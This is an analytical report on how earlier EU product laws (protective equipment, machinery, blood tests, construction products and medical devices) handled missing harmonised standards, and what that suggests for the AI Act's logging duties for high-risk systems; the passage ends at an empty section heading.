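# What earlier EU product rules without harmonised standards predict for the AI Act's logging duties

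## How EU product law relies on technical standards

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs, or automatic records of events while a system operates. A system counts as high-risk either because of its use, such as sorting job applications (Annex III of the Act), or because it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift (Annex I). The logging duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

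A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, is a provider under the AI Act because it develops the system and puts it on the market. An employer that uses the software under its own authority is the deployer. The provider has to make the software record "relevant" events, which might include every ranking, the applicant data behind it, each time a recruiter overruled it, and the version of the model running that day. Storing everything would cost money and accumulate personal data. No official document yet settles which events count as relevant.

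A technical standard should specify what to log. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), such a standard can set a minimum list of things to record, including timestamps, software versions and user actions, and should give criteria for choosing the rest. The JRC doubted that a general standard could list every event for every system, since the right log depends on the system's use, its risks and the volume of data it generates. Providers will therefore need to use some judgement even with a finished standard, and without one they have little else to rely on.

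Makers of other products have already faced a standards gap, a period in which a legal duty applies but no standard with legal effect covers it. The risk recurs because EU legislators set the duties and leave the technical standards to engineers.

### The division of labour since 1985

The European Community once tried to harmonise product rules by writing the technical detail into directives, often one product at a time. In May 1985 the ministers of the member states endorsed a different method, the New Approach. The Council (1985) wanted to halt the spread of "excessively technical separate Directives for each product", and it set out four principles. Legislation would lay down only the essential requirements, which are the general, legally binding aims that a product must meet. Standards bodies would write the technical specifications. Those specifications would remain voluntary. National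 authorities would have to presume that a product made to the standards met the essential requirements, but a producer who took another route would have to prove that its product met them.

The New Legislative Framework of 2008 kept this design and added common rules on testing bodies, conformity assessment and market surveillance. The AI Act follows the same design. Under the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, the Act sets the essential requirements and harmonised standards provide the technical details. The New Legislative Framework may soon change because the Commission put it under review in its 2026 work programme, along with the rules on standardisation and market surveillance (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

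The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) defines essential requirements as stating the results to attain or the hazards to deal with, while leaving the technical solution open, so legislators need not amend the law each time technology changes. To avoid vagueness, the ministers of 1985 wanted requirements precise enough to enforce and for certification bodies to work from "straight away" if no standard existed. The Commission still holds to that principle, which is the legal justification for letting a duty apply before its standards are ready.

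The strength of the justification depends on the law's wording. If a law required a machine guard to withstand a stated force, anyone with a test rig could check it. But to check whether a log contains the relevant events, an inspector must first decide which events are relevant.

### From request to citation

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request to give technical detail to a law's requirements. The request is a formal order. The Commission adopts it after consulting a committee of member states, and the standards bodies must then accept it. The Commission addressed its order for AI to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies, in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. The order covered ten subjects, including record keeping.

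A technical committee, in this case the joint committee JTC 21, then drafts the standards by consensus. The JRC reported in 2024 that progress was slower than participants had expected because they struggled to agree even on which new documents to write and what each should cover. Drafters can save time by adopting an international text from ISO or IEC, the global standards organisations, but the European edition still needs an annex that matches each clause to the legal requirement it aims to cover. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national regulators, a standard has no legal effect without an adequate annex (*Guidance on standardisation for medical devices*, 2024). The guidance also describes how outside consultants check drafts for the Commission at the first committee draft, the public enquiry and the formal vote.

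In the public enquiry, the national standards bodies circulate the draft for votes and comments. Any stakeholder in a member country may comment, even if they don't belong to the national body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. The enquiry on a quality management standard for the AI Act ran for twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* by the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith. The enquiry on the logging draft began on 28 May 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026).

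National members normally hold a formal vote on a draft standard after the enquiry. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip this vote if the enquiry was positive, and called this an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version of the standard, so the first version can be published with known objections unanswered. If the consultants work on AI drafts as they do on medical ones, skipping the vote may also remove their last chance to check a draft and leave more problems for the Commission to find.

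Once the standards bodies have published a standard, the Commission assesses it against the law and against its own request. It can accept the standard, refuse it, or accept it with restrictions. To accept a standard, the Commission cites it by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Since 2018, following a court ruling, it has done this by formal decision. The standard has legal effect only from the date it is cited, so a manufacturer can therefore still be in a standards gap after a European standard has been published. Member states and the European Parliament can object before or after citation.

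Standard-setting takes six years on average, according to the Commission, which proposed in October 2026 to cut this to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). If the six years run from the request for standards, a request made in May 2023 would produce standards in May 2029, after both dates on which the AI Act's logging duty takes effect. A four-year process would have produced them in May 2027.

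### With and without a cited standard

A manufacturer who follows a cited standard gains the presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, calls this a reversal of the burden of proof in *Conformity assessment without current or listed harmonised European standards (hEN)* (2025). According to the European Commission, the presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard aims to cover, and a manufacturer who names a standard in the paperwork without applying it does not benefit from the presumption. The Commission also says that manufacturers must always assess their product's risks, because no standard can be assumed to deal with all of them.

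Following a standard is normally voluntary, whether or not the Commission has cited it, though medical device law makes a small exception for symbols and colour codes. A manufacturer who does without a cited standard, by choice or because none exists, must prove conformity by other means. Bitkom advises such firms to start with the essential requirements and a risk analysis that includes foreseeable misuse, and then to look for another specification that reflects current practice. This could be an uncited European standard, an international or national standard, an industry specification, or the firm's own solution.

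The provider of the ranking software might identify wrongful rejection as a risk, conclude that an investigator would need to reconstruct any single ranking, and derive its list of events to log from that need. It may borrow categories from the draft European standard. It then has to explain in the technical file, the dossier that an authority can demand, why the list is sufficient. The Commission expects more detail from this provider than from a firm that uses a cited standard, for instance a deeper risk assessment or an analysis of the gaps between the chosen specification and the law.

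Such an argument is judged against the state of the art, which is roughly what specialists currently accept as good practice. The Medical Device Coordination Group points out that EU law does not define the term. Regulators commonly treat the latest editions of standards as evidence of the state of the art, whether or not those standards are cited in the Official Journal. But following an uncited standard does not by itself establish compliance, so a firm that does so must still show that its product meets the legal requirements. Authorities and notified bodies generally may not insist on a particular standard.

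### Who checks, and what a gap does to their work

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing, before sale, that a product meets the law's requirements. Under internal control, the manufacturer carries out the whole procedure itself. For some products, the law also requires a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. Market surveillance authorities are public bodies that check products already on the market. They can order correction or withdrawal, or impose fines.

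When there is no harmonised standard, a manufacturer using internal control writes the specification and also judges the product against it. No one outside the firm reviews its reasoning before the product is sold. Depending on how cautious they are, firms may record far more than they need to or adopt the reading of "relevant" that is cheapest to implement.

Notified bodies can gain clients when harmonised standards are missing. Some laws, including the directives on toys and radio equipment, make the choice of procedure depend on cited standards, so a manufacturer without one may lose the option of internal control. Under other laws, a manufacturer can still hire a notified body voluntarily. Bitkom recommends this only where absolutely necessary, because it adds cost and time and the manufacturer remains fully responsible. Notified bodies also have no cited standard to work from, and two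 of them may read the same requirement differently.

The 1985 design was stricter on this point. The Council called for an attestation from an independent body when a manufacturer used no standard. Where no European standard existed, it temporarily allowed approved national standards to provide the presumption of conformity. Neither safeguard is a general rule today, so a product can go on sale with no standard and no outside check, which the ministers of 1985 did not intend.

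Market surveillance matters more when there is no cited standard. Instead of checking a product against a standard clause by clause, an inspector has to decide whether the manufacturer's reasoning, set out in a file written for that product, satisfies a generally worded legal requirement. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof, which formally favours the authority. In practice, the lack of a standard may well favour the manufacturer, because the authority needs staff who can follow an unfamiliar technical argument and defend a contrary view in court.

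### Five ways of filling a gap

Earlier EU product laws show five responses to missing standards, sometimes several at once:

1. Legislators postpone the duty. This removes the gap by removing the obligation, and the public waits longer for the protection.
2. The Commission keeps an old standard in force, so that manufacturers retain a presumption of conformity. The standard may lag behind current practice.
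3. The Commission adopts common specifications, technical rules of its own that serve as a fallback where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. Depending on the law, these are mandatory or give a presumption of conformity.
4. Officials issue guidance on how they read the requirements. It can appear fairly quickly and steer both firms and inspectors, but it binds neither the courts nor, usually, anyone else.
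5. Firms turn to industry or international standards. These offer the most technical detail at short notice and carry no presumption of conformity.

AI logging has fewer options than the list suggests, because the AI Act is the EU's first law on AI and there is no standard cited under an earlier AI law to keep. International standards are a more promising source, though the JRC found that existing ISO and IEC work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals' health, safety and rights. An international standard on AI logging is being prepared alongside the European one. Neither was final on 5 June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

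### Judging enforcement

Whether a substitute for harmonised standards works depends partly on enforcement quality, meaning how reliably authorities detect breaches, treat like cases alike and get breaches corrected. Detection can be assessed by how many products authorities inspect and what share of the faulty ones they find. The best test of consistency is to compare how two authorities or two notified bodies judge the same product or the same kind of log. Correction can be assessed by what follows a finding, such as a repair, a withdrawal or a fine, and how long it takes.

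A standards gap could plausibly weaken detection, consistency and correction. Inspectors without a benchmark may miss breaches, offices in different countries may settle on different readings, and firms have more room to contest an order. The size of the damage is hard to establish because EU data on all three are thin. In March 2026 the European Commission (2026) told Parliament that it had opened a consultation to evaluate the 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation, the main EU law on such checks. *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, from KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, reports that the European Commission regards a lack of product conformity as a problem in the single market. That judgement covers products with and without cited standards, so it cannot isolate the effect of a gap.

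Detection is the hardest to measure. Authorities can count the faulty products they caught, but someone would have to test a random sample to estimate the share they missed. For a requirement without a standard, the testers would first have to agree on what counts as a fault. Much of the evidence is therefore indirect and consists of queues at notified bodies, repeated postponements, complaints from regulators and manufacturers, and the occasional lawsuit. Such evidence is more useful for identifying strain than for measuring compliance. A lawsuit, for example, shows that two parties read a requirement differently, but not how many other products went uninspected.

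## Protective equipment, machinery and blood tests, 1989 to 2011

Three early product laws had problems with standards, and each led to a different remedy. Ministers gave makers of protective equipment more time under national rules. The Commission let machine builders keep using an old standard. It wrote the technical rules itself for the riskiest blood tests.

### Protective equipment: more time under national rules

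*Council Directive 89/686/EEC* (1989) covered almost anything people wear or hold for protection, from gardening gloves to breathing apparatus. Its requirements were general. For example, a harness for work at height had to minimise the wearer's drop and keep the braking force below the level that causes injury, but the directive gave no figure for either.

Manufacturers of the simplest items could declare conformity themselves. All other items needed a type-examination, in which a notified body checked the design file and tested a model before series production began.

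Ministers expected the harmonised standards to be "very numerous" and to take a great deal of work, so they included a short transition. Member states had to apply the directive from 1 July 1992, but equipment that needed a type-examination and had no harmonised standard could stay under existing national arrangements until 31 December 1992.

Those six months were not enough. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/95/EEC* (1993) allowed equipment that met national rules to stay on sale until 30 June 1995. The Council gave three reasons: member states and the trade had reported that the transition was too short, some standards would not be ready when the directive began to apply, and the new system of control and certification was not developed enough. Finishing the standards would therefore not have solved the problem by itself.

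The European Commission's later guide, *Useful facts in relation to the Personal Protective Equipment (PPE) Directive 89/686/EEC*, gives an idea of how long the standards took. It dates the standard for ear muffs to 1993, for industrial safety helmets to 1995 and for firefighters' helmets to 1997. Some of these may be revised editions, but if the firefighters' standard was new, it came after even the longer transition had ended.

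During the extension, manufacturers could follow either the directive or the national rules in force on 30 June 1992. Unlike in the first transition, they had this choice even where a harmonised standard existed. According to the Council of the European Communities, the national rules were often very detailed on design, testing and certification, and differed significantly between countries. Users therefore kept their existing protection, but manufacturers still had to deal with these differences.

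When a manufacturer chose the directive and had no standard to follow, the notified body first had to make an extra check that the manufacturer's own specifications were suitable for meeting the basic requirements. It then examined the file and tested the model against those specifications. Someone outside the firm therefore reviewed its reasoning before sale, which does not happen under internal control.

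The Council adopted the extension on 29 October 1993, ten months after the first transition had lapsed. During those ten months, the directive no longer allowed national arrangements for equipment without a standard. Some countries had only just put the directive into national law. In the United Kingdom, a minister signed the Department of Trade and Industry's *The Personal Protective Equipment (EC Directive) Regulations 1992* (1992) on 10 December 1992, more than five months after the directive was supposed to apply.

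The 1989 directive on protective equipment had placed motorcycle helmets in its strictest class, for equipment that protects against mortal danger, where a notified body also checks production. In 1993 the Council of the European Communities removed helmets from the directive until specific requirements could be introduced, because it feared that without harmonised standards neither adequate protection nor adequate checks would be assured. This decision is hard to reconcile with the 1985 principle that essential requirements should be precise enough to work without standards. Ministers evidently trusted the older national rules for helmets more than general requirements applied by a notified body.

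The 1989 directive required a country that took dangerous equipment off the market to tell the Commission whether the cause was a breach of the requirements, a badly applied standard or a flaw in the standard. These notices could have shown whether equipment made without standards failed more often, but neither directive contains figures from them or any other evidence on enforcement.

Postponement was a fairly safe remedy here because detailed national rules remained in force. It offers less protection under the AI Act, since the EU had no earlier AI law to fall back on.

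### Machinery: two more years for an old standard

A machine's safety controls prevent injury, for instance by keeping the blade of a paper-cutting guillotine still while the operator's hand is beneath it. For years, builders designed these controls to the 1996 European standard EN 954-1, which sorted them into five Categories according to how the circuit was built and how it behaved when something failed. A designer could judge much of this from the circuit diagram, for example by checking whether a second channel would stop the blade if the first failed.

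Its replacement, EN ISO 13849-1, kept the Categories but added a measure of reliability. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2009), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, explains the method. The designer first asks whether an injury would be irreversible, whether the operator is often in the danger zone, and whether the operator could avoid the accident. The answers determine which of five performance levels, a to e, the control must reach.

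Each level is a range for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level a is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and level e is between one in 10 million and one in 100 million. The guide's worked example, a guillotine, needs level e. To show that a control reaches its level, the designer has to know how long the components run on average before they fail dangerously and what share of failures the self-tests detect, and must also guard against a single cause disabling both channels. Under the old method, two circuits with the same layout could be in the same Category even if one used much less reliable parts.

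CEN approved the new standard in October 2006, and builders could use either it or EN 954-1 for three years. The presumption of conformity for EN 954-1 was due to end on 28 December 2009, the day before a new Machinery Directive took effect. Many builders were not ready. According to Drives & Controls' *EC delays Machinery Directive changes by at least three years*, they complained mainly that the new method required failure data that often did not exist yet. Free software from the German institute helped with the calculations, but builders still needed data from their component suppliers.

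The Commission had cited the new standard in September 2009, so there was strictly no standards gap, but firms could not yet apply it. Losing the old standard could also have changed how they had to prove conformity. Hauke and colleagues explain that the new directive set special procedures for certain listed products unless the manufacturer followed a cited standard, and that the list now included logic units that carry out safety functions.

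The Commission reversed its position twice in late 2009. In September, CEN confirmed that the old standard would keep its legal effect until the end of 2012, according to MachineBuilding.net's *EN 954-1, official confirmation of extended transition period* (2009). By 24 September the Commission had reversed that decision. In December its machinery working group agreed to an extension, and CEN then gave the new end date as 31 December 2011.

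Days later, an updated list of standards for the new directive appeared without EN 954-1. It also lacked other important standards, as Process Engineering's *'Vital' standards missing from new Machinery Directive list* (2009) reported. On 29 December, the day the directive began to apply, the European Commission (2009) put the extension into legal effect with a notice in the Official Journal that gave no reasons.

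In *EN 954-1 and the role of standards makers and legislators* (2009), Jon Severn, the editor of MachineBuilding.net, criticised the process before the outcome was decided. He pointed out that machine builders would have about three weeks between the final decision and the deadline. He also wrote that a member of a standards committee had tried to find out what had gone wrong and had found no paper trail.

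Other critics objected to the old method itself. Paul Laidler, a safety consultant who welcomed the delay, warned in Drives & Controls that EN 954-1 did not cover programmable safety equipment. Peter Still of Schneider Electric called the standard "not really rigorous enough" for many modern and complex machines. Schneider sold products designed to help builders meet the new standards, so it had an interest in the change. But Still conceded in Process Engineering's *EC reverses decision on machinery standard extension* that the old standard was acceptable for many applications.

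Severn, in *EN 954-1 and ten reasons not to use it*, added that the old standard did not deal with failures with a common cause, or with how often certain systems should test themselves. These gaps could leave a machine's controls too weak. He also thought the standard could waste money, because designers often found one high-risk area on a machine and then built the entire machine to the highest Category.

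The British standards body, BSI, records in the foreword to its edition, *Safety of machinery* (2007), that the UK voted against the new standard, EN ISO 13849-1. The UK committee feared that it might lead to complex programmable systems with inappropriate safety performance, and BSI recommended a different standard, EN 62061, for such systems. Forcing every builder to switch to EN ISO 13849-1 on time would therefore not necessarily have fixed the old standard's main weakness.

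According to Severn, the extension did not let a builder rely on EN 954-1 when claiming conformity with a machine-specific standard that already referred to its replacement. In other cases, for two years, inspectors had to accept a Category from one builder and a calculated failure probability from another as evidence for similar machines. This may have made consistent treatment harder, but neither Severn nor Drives & Controls reports inspections, withdrawals or accidents that would test this.

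Late AI standards could cause a similar problem even if the Commission cites them before the logging duty takes effect. A provider whose ranking software runs on another company's model may need that company to report each version change, just as machine builders needed failure data from their suppliers.

### Blood tests: numbers set by the Commission

An in vitro diagnostic is a test on a sample taken from the body, such as blood. The EU's 1998 directive on these products (98/79/EC, since replaced by a 2017 regulation) followed the usual pattern of essential requirements and harmonised standards. But for a short list of high-risk tests, including those for blood groups, HIV and hepatitis B and C, the Commission would adopt "common technical specifications", an early form of what EU law now calls common specifications.

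The *Commission Decision of 7 May 2002 on common technical specifications* (2002) presents these specifications as a national practice that the EU took over, not as a substitute for late standards. Public authorities in some member states already set the specifications for tests that protect the blood supply and organ donation. Scientific experts from various interested parties helped draft the EU specifications. Tests that met them gained a presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but manufacturers generally had to comply with these specifications. They could depart from them only for duly justified reasons and with a solution that was at least equivalent.

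The specifications were precise. For example, under the 2002 text, an HIV test for screening donated blood had to detect every sample known to be positive. It also needed a specificity of at least 99.5% on blood donations, meaning it could wrongly flag at most five in every 1,000 uninfected donations. The table gives the main sample requirements from a later version of the European Commission's decision, as amended in 2009 and 2019, so the 2002 sample counts may have been different.

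| Samples | Minimum number | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for HIV-1 | 400 | All detected |
| Positive for HIV-2 | 100 | All detected |
| Series of samples from people becoming infected | 20 series, plus 10 more | In line with the state of the art |
| Samples from very early infection | 40 | In line with the state of the art |
| Unselected blood donors | 5,000 | Specificity of at least 99.5% |
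| Hospital patients | 200 | No separate figure |
| Samples likely to cause false alarms, such as those from pregnant women | 100 | No separate figure |

Most of this is easy to check. A test fails if it detects only 499 of 500 positive samples, or if it gives more than 25 false alarms among 5,000 uninfected donors. Two notified bodies reading the same file should reach the same answer, and a manufacturer would struggle to dispute it in court.

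The rules also made it harder for manufacturers to choose easy samples. The European Commission's 2002 text required consecutive, unselected donations from at least two donation centres, including donations from first-time donors. Manufacturers also had to compare the new test directly with an established one.

A test could pass and still miss some infections. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a test that detects all of 500 randomly chosen positive samples could still miss up to about 0.6% of infections. Some requirements also still called for judgement. Detection of early infection only had to match the state of the art, and someone had to decide whether a manufacturer's alternative was "at least equivalent".

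The Commission could set such numbers because laboratories can establish independently whether a sample contains HIV. A tester could similarly make 500 known changes in the ranking software, such as overruling a ranking as a recruiter would, and count how many appear in the log. The count would make it easier to check whether the software records overruled rankings, but someone would first have to decide that these are relevant events.

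Specifications that set fixed numbers also need updating. The European Commission (2009) revised the blood-test specifications to reflect technical progress, including improvements in test sensitivity. It replaced the annex later that year, added requirements for variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease tests in 2011, and changed the HIV requirements again in 2019. A specification for AI logs would probably need similar updates as AI systems change.

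The 2002 decision sets out what a test must achieve, but it contains no enforcement data, so it does not show how often notified bodies rejected a test or whether authorities found failing tests on the market.

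## Construction products and the court rulings on standards, 1989 to 2024

The Commission itself wrote the blood-test specifications, which were close to compulsory. In construction, standards written by private bodies became compulsory, so a missing or rejected standard causes more trouble there than under most product laws. A dispute over crushed stone beneath an Irish building led the Commission to check standards more strictly for every kind of product.

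### Nine years without a standard

Unlike most product laws, the Construction Products Directive (89/106/EEC), which applied from 1991, set requirements for the finished building rather than the product. A building had to be strong enough and safe in a fire, for example, and each country decided how strong and how safe. A bag of cement cannot meet such a requirement by itself, so its manufacturer can only measure properties such as strength after 28 days and declare the results, which a builder can use to judge whether the cement suits the job.

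The harmonised standard sets the common method for measuring and declaring these properties. Without one, the manufacturer has no agreed figures to declare and normally cannot use the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules and may be sold in every member state. A cement maker's only alternative is to ask a designated body for an individual technical assessment, whereas a toy maker can still argue that its own solution satisfies the law. The Construction Products Regulation of 2011, which replaced the directive, kept this design and required a declaration of performance for any product that a cited standard covers.

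The AI Act works like the toy rules in this respect, so the provider of the ranking software can sell it without a logging standard.

The first harmonised standard for any construction product was EN 197-1, on common cements, which CEN (2008) dates to 2000. In the early 1980s the drafting committee planned to cover only cements familiar in most of western Europe and to leave regional ones to national standards. A draft based on that plan failed to win a majority in 1989, because a few countries wanted all their own cements included and the new directive seemed to require it. CEN reports that after 2000, national differences over which cements resist sulfates also complicated work on a standard for sulfate-resisting cements.

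During the 1990s, differing national rules filled the gap, as they had for protective equipment.

### Germany's extra requirements

When the European standards did arrive, Germany thought that some of them left out properties that matter for safety. It kept national lists of construction rules, the *Bauregellisten*, and demanded that certain products meet additional requirements and carry the German Ü mark even if they already had the CE marking. The European Commission announced in *Free movement of goods* (2012) that it would take Germany to court because manufacturers from other countries had great difficulty selling there.

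The Court of Justice ruled against Germany in *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (2014). A country that considers a harmonised standard inadequate must use the objection procedures in EU law rather than impose its own requirements on CE-marked products. The case concerned pipe seals, mineral wool insulation, and gates, windows and outside doors, but *The EU and the “Ü” (UE)*, an article in the concrete industry magazine BFT International, pointed out that the principle applied more widely and had alarmed many manufacturers.

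According to the German Environment Ministry's *Construction products*, Germany then used the official procedure to object to six standards in 2015 because it saw risks to building safety, health and the environment. The Commission dismissed the objections on wood flooring and sports surfaces, and Germany sued. The EU courts rejected its case in 2019 and again on appeal in 2020. Where a standard omits a property, Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, now points manufacturers to additional technical documentation until harmonisation is complete.

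An incomplete standard can therefore restrict an authority more than a missing one. Germany could apply its own rules before a standard existed, but afterwards it could no longer demand tests for properties that the standard left out. A similar problem could arise with AI logs. If a cited standard omitted overruled rankings, an authority that thought them relevant would have to rebut the presumption of conformity or get the standard changed, because it could not add them to a national list.

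Countries kept adding national requirements after the 2014 ruling. In 2021 the European Parliament complained that missing and incomplete standards had led them to set further requirements for construction products, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work.

### Crushed stone and EU law

In 2005 James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ireland, using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt as fill beneath the floors. The building cracked badly after completion. The Irish High Court accepted that the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make fill swell when damp, as Keating Chambers' *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt* (2014) recounts. Repairs cost the builder €1.6 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*, and it sued Irish Asphalt.

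The contract required stone that met an Irish standard. That standard implemented a harmonised European one, which CEN had written under a Commission mandate (RENFORCE Blog, 2017). The Irish Supreme Court therefore needed to know how to interpret the European text, for instance whether a court could use only the tests named in the standard, and at what date the stone had to comply. It doubted whether the EU's judges could answer these questions, because they interpret EU law and a private association had written the standard.

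The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because the standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The judges relied on the Commission's role in ordering the standard, supervising the work and giving the result legal effect by citing it. The legal scholar Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, expected the judgment to draw the courts further into technical standardisation.

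The European standard did little to help the supplier, because the Court held that the directive's presumption that a compliant product is fit for use did not bind an Irish judge applying ordinary sales law. The same reasoning would probably apply to the ranking software. A provider that followed a cited logging standard would be in a good position with the authorities, but an employer could still sue the provider if the logs were useless for the purpose agreed in their contract.

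### Stricter checks and a growing backlog

If a cited standard is part of EU law, the Commission is partly responsible for what it contains. The Medical Device Coordination Group reads the 2016 judgment as requiring the Commission to assess each standard thoroughly before citing it. The judgment also led the Commission to switch to formal citation decisions in 2018.

Outside consultants assess draft standards. An independent contractor manages them for the Commission, and they must remain independent of the standards bodies whose work they judge. Up to seven of them cover medical devices and other healthcare products. Their reports do not bind the Commission, which can refuse a standard even if the consultant approved it at every stage.

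Later rulings gave the Commission more reason to be careful. In the *Anstar* case of 2017, the Court of Justice held that nobody may read a harmonised standard more broadly than the order that commissioned it. *Global Garden Products*, decided the same year by the General Court, the EU's lower court, concerned the change of machinery directives that had caused the trouble over EN 954-1. The court held that manufacturers could keep relying on a standard cited under the old directive until the Commission expressly withdrew the citation, even if a newer standard had replaced it. The Commission now writes explicit withdrawals into its decisions.

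Construction suffered most visibly from the stricter checks. CENELEC's *Key elements of hENs under the CPR* (2019), a presentation on standards under the Construction Products Regulation, reports that CEN proposed 19 construction standards for citation in 2019 and that the Commission had cited none of them, although their quality had improved on average. It also breaks down the reasons for refusing construction standards. The shares add up to more than 100% because a single standard could have several faults.

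| Problem | Share of standards affected |
|---|---|
| Requirements outside the annex that links the standard to the law, or voluntary marks | 28.5% |
| Unsuitable wording, errors or terms from the old directive | 26.6% |
| New or changed thresholds | 21.7% |
| Product properties that were new, missing or different from the Commission's order | 21.3% |
| New or changed performance classes | 20.3% |
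| Faults in the rules on verification and factory control | 18.4% |
| References to national requirements | 12.6% |
| Pass or fail criteria | 12.1% |
| Opposition from a member state | 2.9% |

Every percentage in the breakdown corresponds to a whole number of standards if the total was 207. The backlog was therefore probably about 200 standards, though some may have been corrected versions of earlier ones.

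Since construction standards are compulsory, manufacturers had to keep using the old cited versions. This did little harm to makers of familiar products, but new products fared worse. When the revision of EN 197-1, the cement standard, stalled, ZKG's *Harmonised cement standards for the single market* reports that this delayed the sale of cements with lower carbon emissions. The industry eventually put the new cements into a separate, non-harmonised standard, EN 197-5.

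### Too much law, or too little care?

Standards bodies and industry groups have complained that the Commission now examines technical documents as if they were legislation, and delays sound work over formalities. Small Business Standards' *Construction products manufacturers and contractors urgently need a standardisation system that works* called for a more flexible approach that lets industry propose technical solutions, and for joint action to clear the backlog. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wants simpler revisions of existing harmonised standards and no penalties for drafting delays.

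The refusals lend some support to both sides. The Commission's best example is thresholds, which set a minimum that a product must reach, so a new one can push existing products off the market. Manufacturers sit on the committees that write standards, and some of them would benefit if a competitor's product failed. When the resulting text is compulsory and part of EU law, it seems reasonable for a public authority to decide whether to allow a threshold at all. The same goes for references to national requirements, which could bring back the trade barriers the standard was supposed to remove.

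The complaint is more convincing on wording. More than a quarter of the standards had unsuitable language, errors or outdated terms, and an editor could presumably have fixed many of these problems in days. Governments opposed very few standards, so most of the objections seem to have come from the Commission's own reading of the law.

Some of the delay also began with the Commission's mandates, its orders for standards to be written. Many construction standards rested on mandates issued under the old directive. A committee that updated a standard to cover a new property could exceed its mandate, and after *Anstar* the Commission had good grounds to refuse the updated standard. Only the Commission could solve this, by issuing a new mandate. It ordered the AI standards before the AI Act had its final text, so it has to keep that order in line with the Act to avoid the same problem.

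On balance, the Commission had good reasons to check the substance of the standards strictly, but it applied the checks too late in the process and to orders it had let go out of date. We cannot tell from the refusal figures whether the strictness was worth the delay, because they do not show how many of the rejected standards would have led to unsafe buildings.

Enforcement was weak as well. In its 2022 proposal for a new construction law, summarised in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)144* (2022), the Commission acknowledged that the existing rules had underperformed on both standards and market surveillance. It did not claim that one failure had caused the other.

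The proposal became Regulation (EU) 2024/3110, and the Commission is now replacing the old mandates one product family at a time. A 2025 order requires drafters to include only product-specific provisions and not to support any other legal requirements, which should prevent several of the faults in the table. If the standards bodies still fail to deliver, the Commission can set the technical rules itself. *Cement standards*, from the European cement association Cembureau, reports that the Commission has issued a new order for cement and that the revision of EN 197-1 is under way. The change will be slow because parts of the 2011 regulation can remain in force until January 2040.

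The Commission's October 2026 proposal on standardisation would help with gaps in other sectors too. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), firms could use interim documents to support their claim of conformity while a full standard is being prepared. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the reform. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal.

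### Who may read the standards

Standards bodies have long sold their documents, a practice that became harder to defend once the documents counted as law. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to harmonised standards on toy safety, and it refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal and held that EU citizens should have access to these standards.

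The applicants' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of European standardisation, while CEN and CENELEC stressed that the judgment left their copyright intact (Euronews, 2024). So far the narrower reading has largely prevailed. KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards* counts 3,614 harmonised standards among the 24,982 European standards in early 2026. The German standards body, DIN, offers 446 of the harmonised ones, about one in eight, free to read online, but visitors have to pay to download or print them. DIN's sales arm told KAN that it had not yet lost money, partly because standards bodies interpret the ruling so narrowly.

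In April 2026 the Court of Justice extended the principle to international standards named in a directive. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted the authorities to stop measuring cigarette emissions by the ISO method that EU tobacco law prescribes and use a different one. It objected that smokers partly block the filter when they hold a cigarette, and a Dutch court had agreed that the ISO method did not take enough account of this. According to the Court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the public must have free access to such standards, and the EU must bear the cost. But the foundation had already seen the standards, so it could not insist on another method. Free access therefore lets outsiders check a product against the prescribed test without entitling them to a better one.

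ISO and IEC oppose the release of their own texts and sued the Commission in December 2024 over its handling of requests for access. According to the notice of *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), they argue that the Commission did not consult them, failed to assess whether an overriding public interest justified disclosing international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones, and ignored possible harm to international relations. The General Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

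The result of the ISO and IEC case could affect AI logging, since one of the draft standards is an ISO/IEC text. The April 2026 judgment favours free access, but it concerned a test method that the law made compulsory, whereas following an AI standard will be voluntary. If ISO and IEC win, a rejected job applicant may have to buy the standard to find out what the ranking software should have recorded.

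## Medical devices without harmonised standards, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 the EU replaced its medical device directives with two regulations. The Medical Devices Regulation (2017/745) covers products from bandages to pacemakers. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (2017/746) covers diagnostic tests, including the high-risk ones for which the Commission had written specifications in 2002. The Medical Devices Regulation took effect with no cited standards, and five years later the Commission had cited fewer than a quarter of the standards it had ordered.

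### Five years of citations

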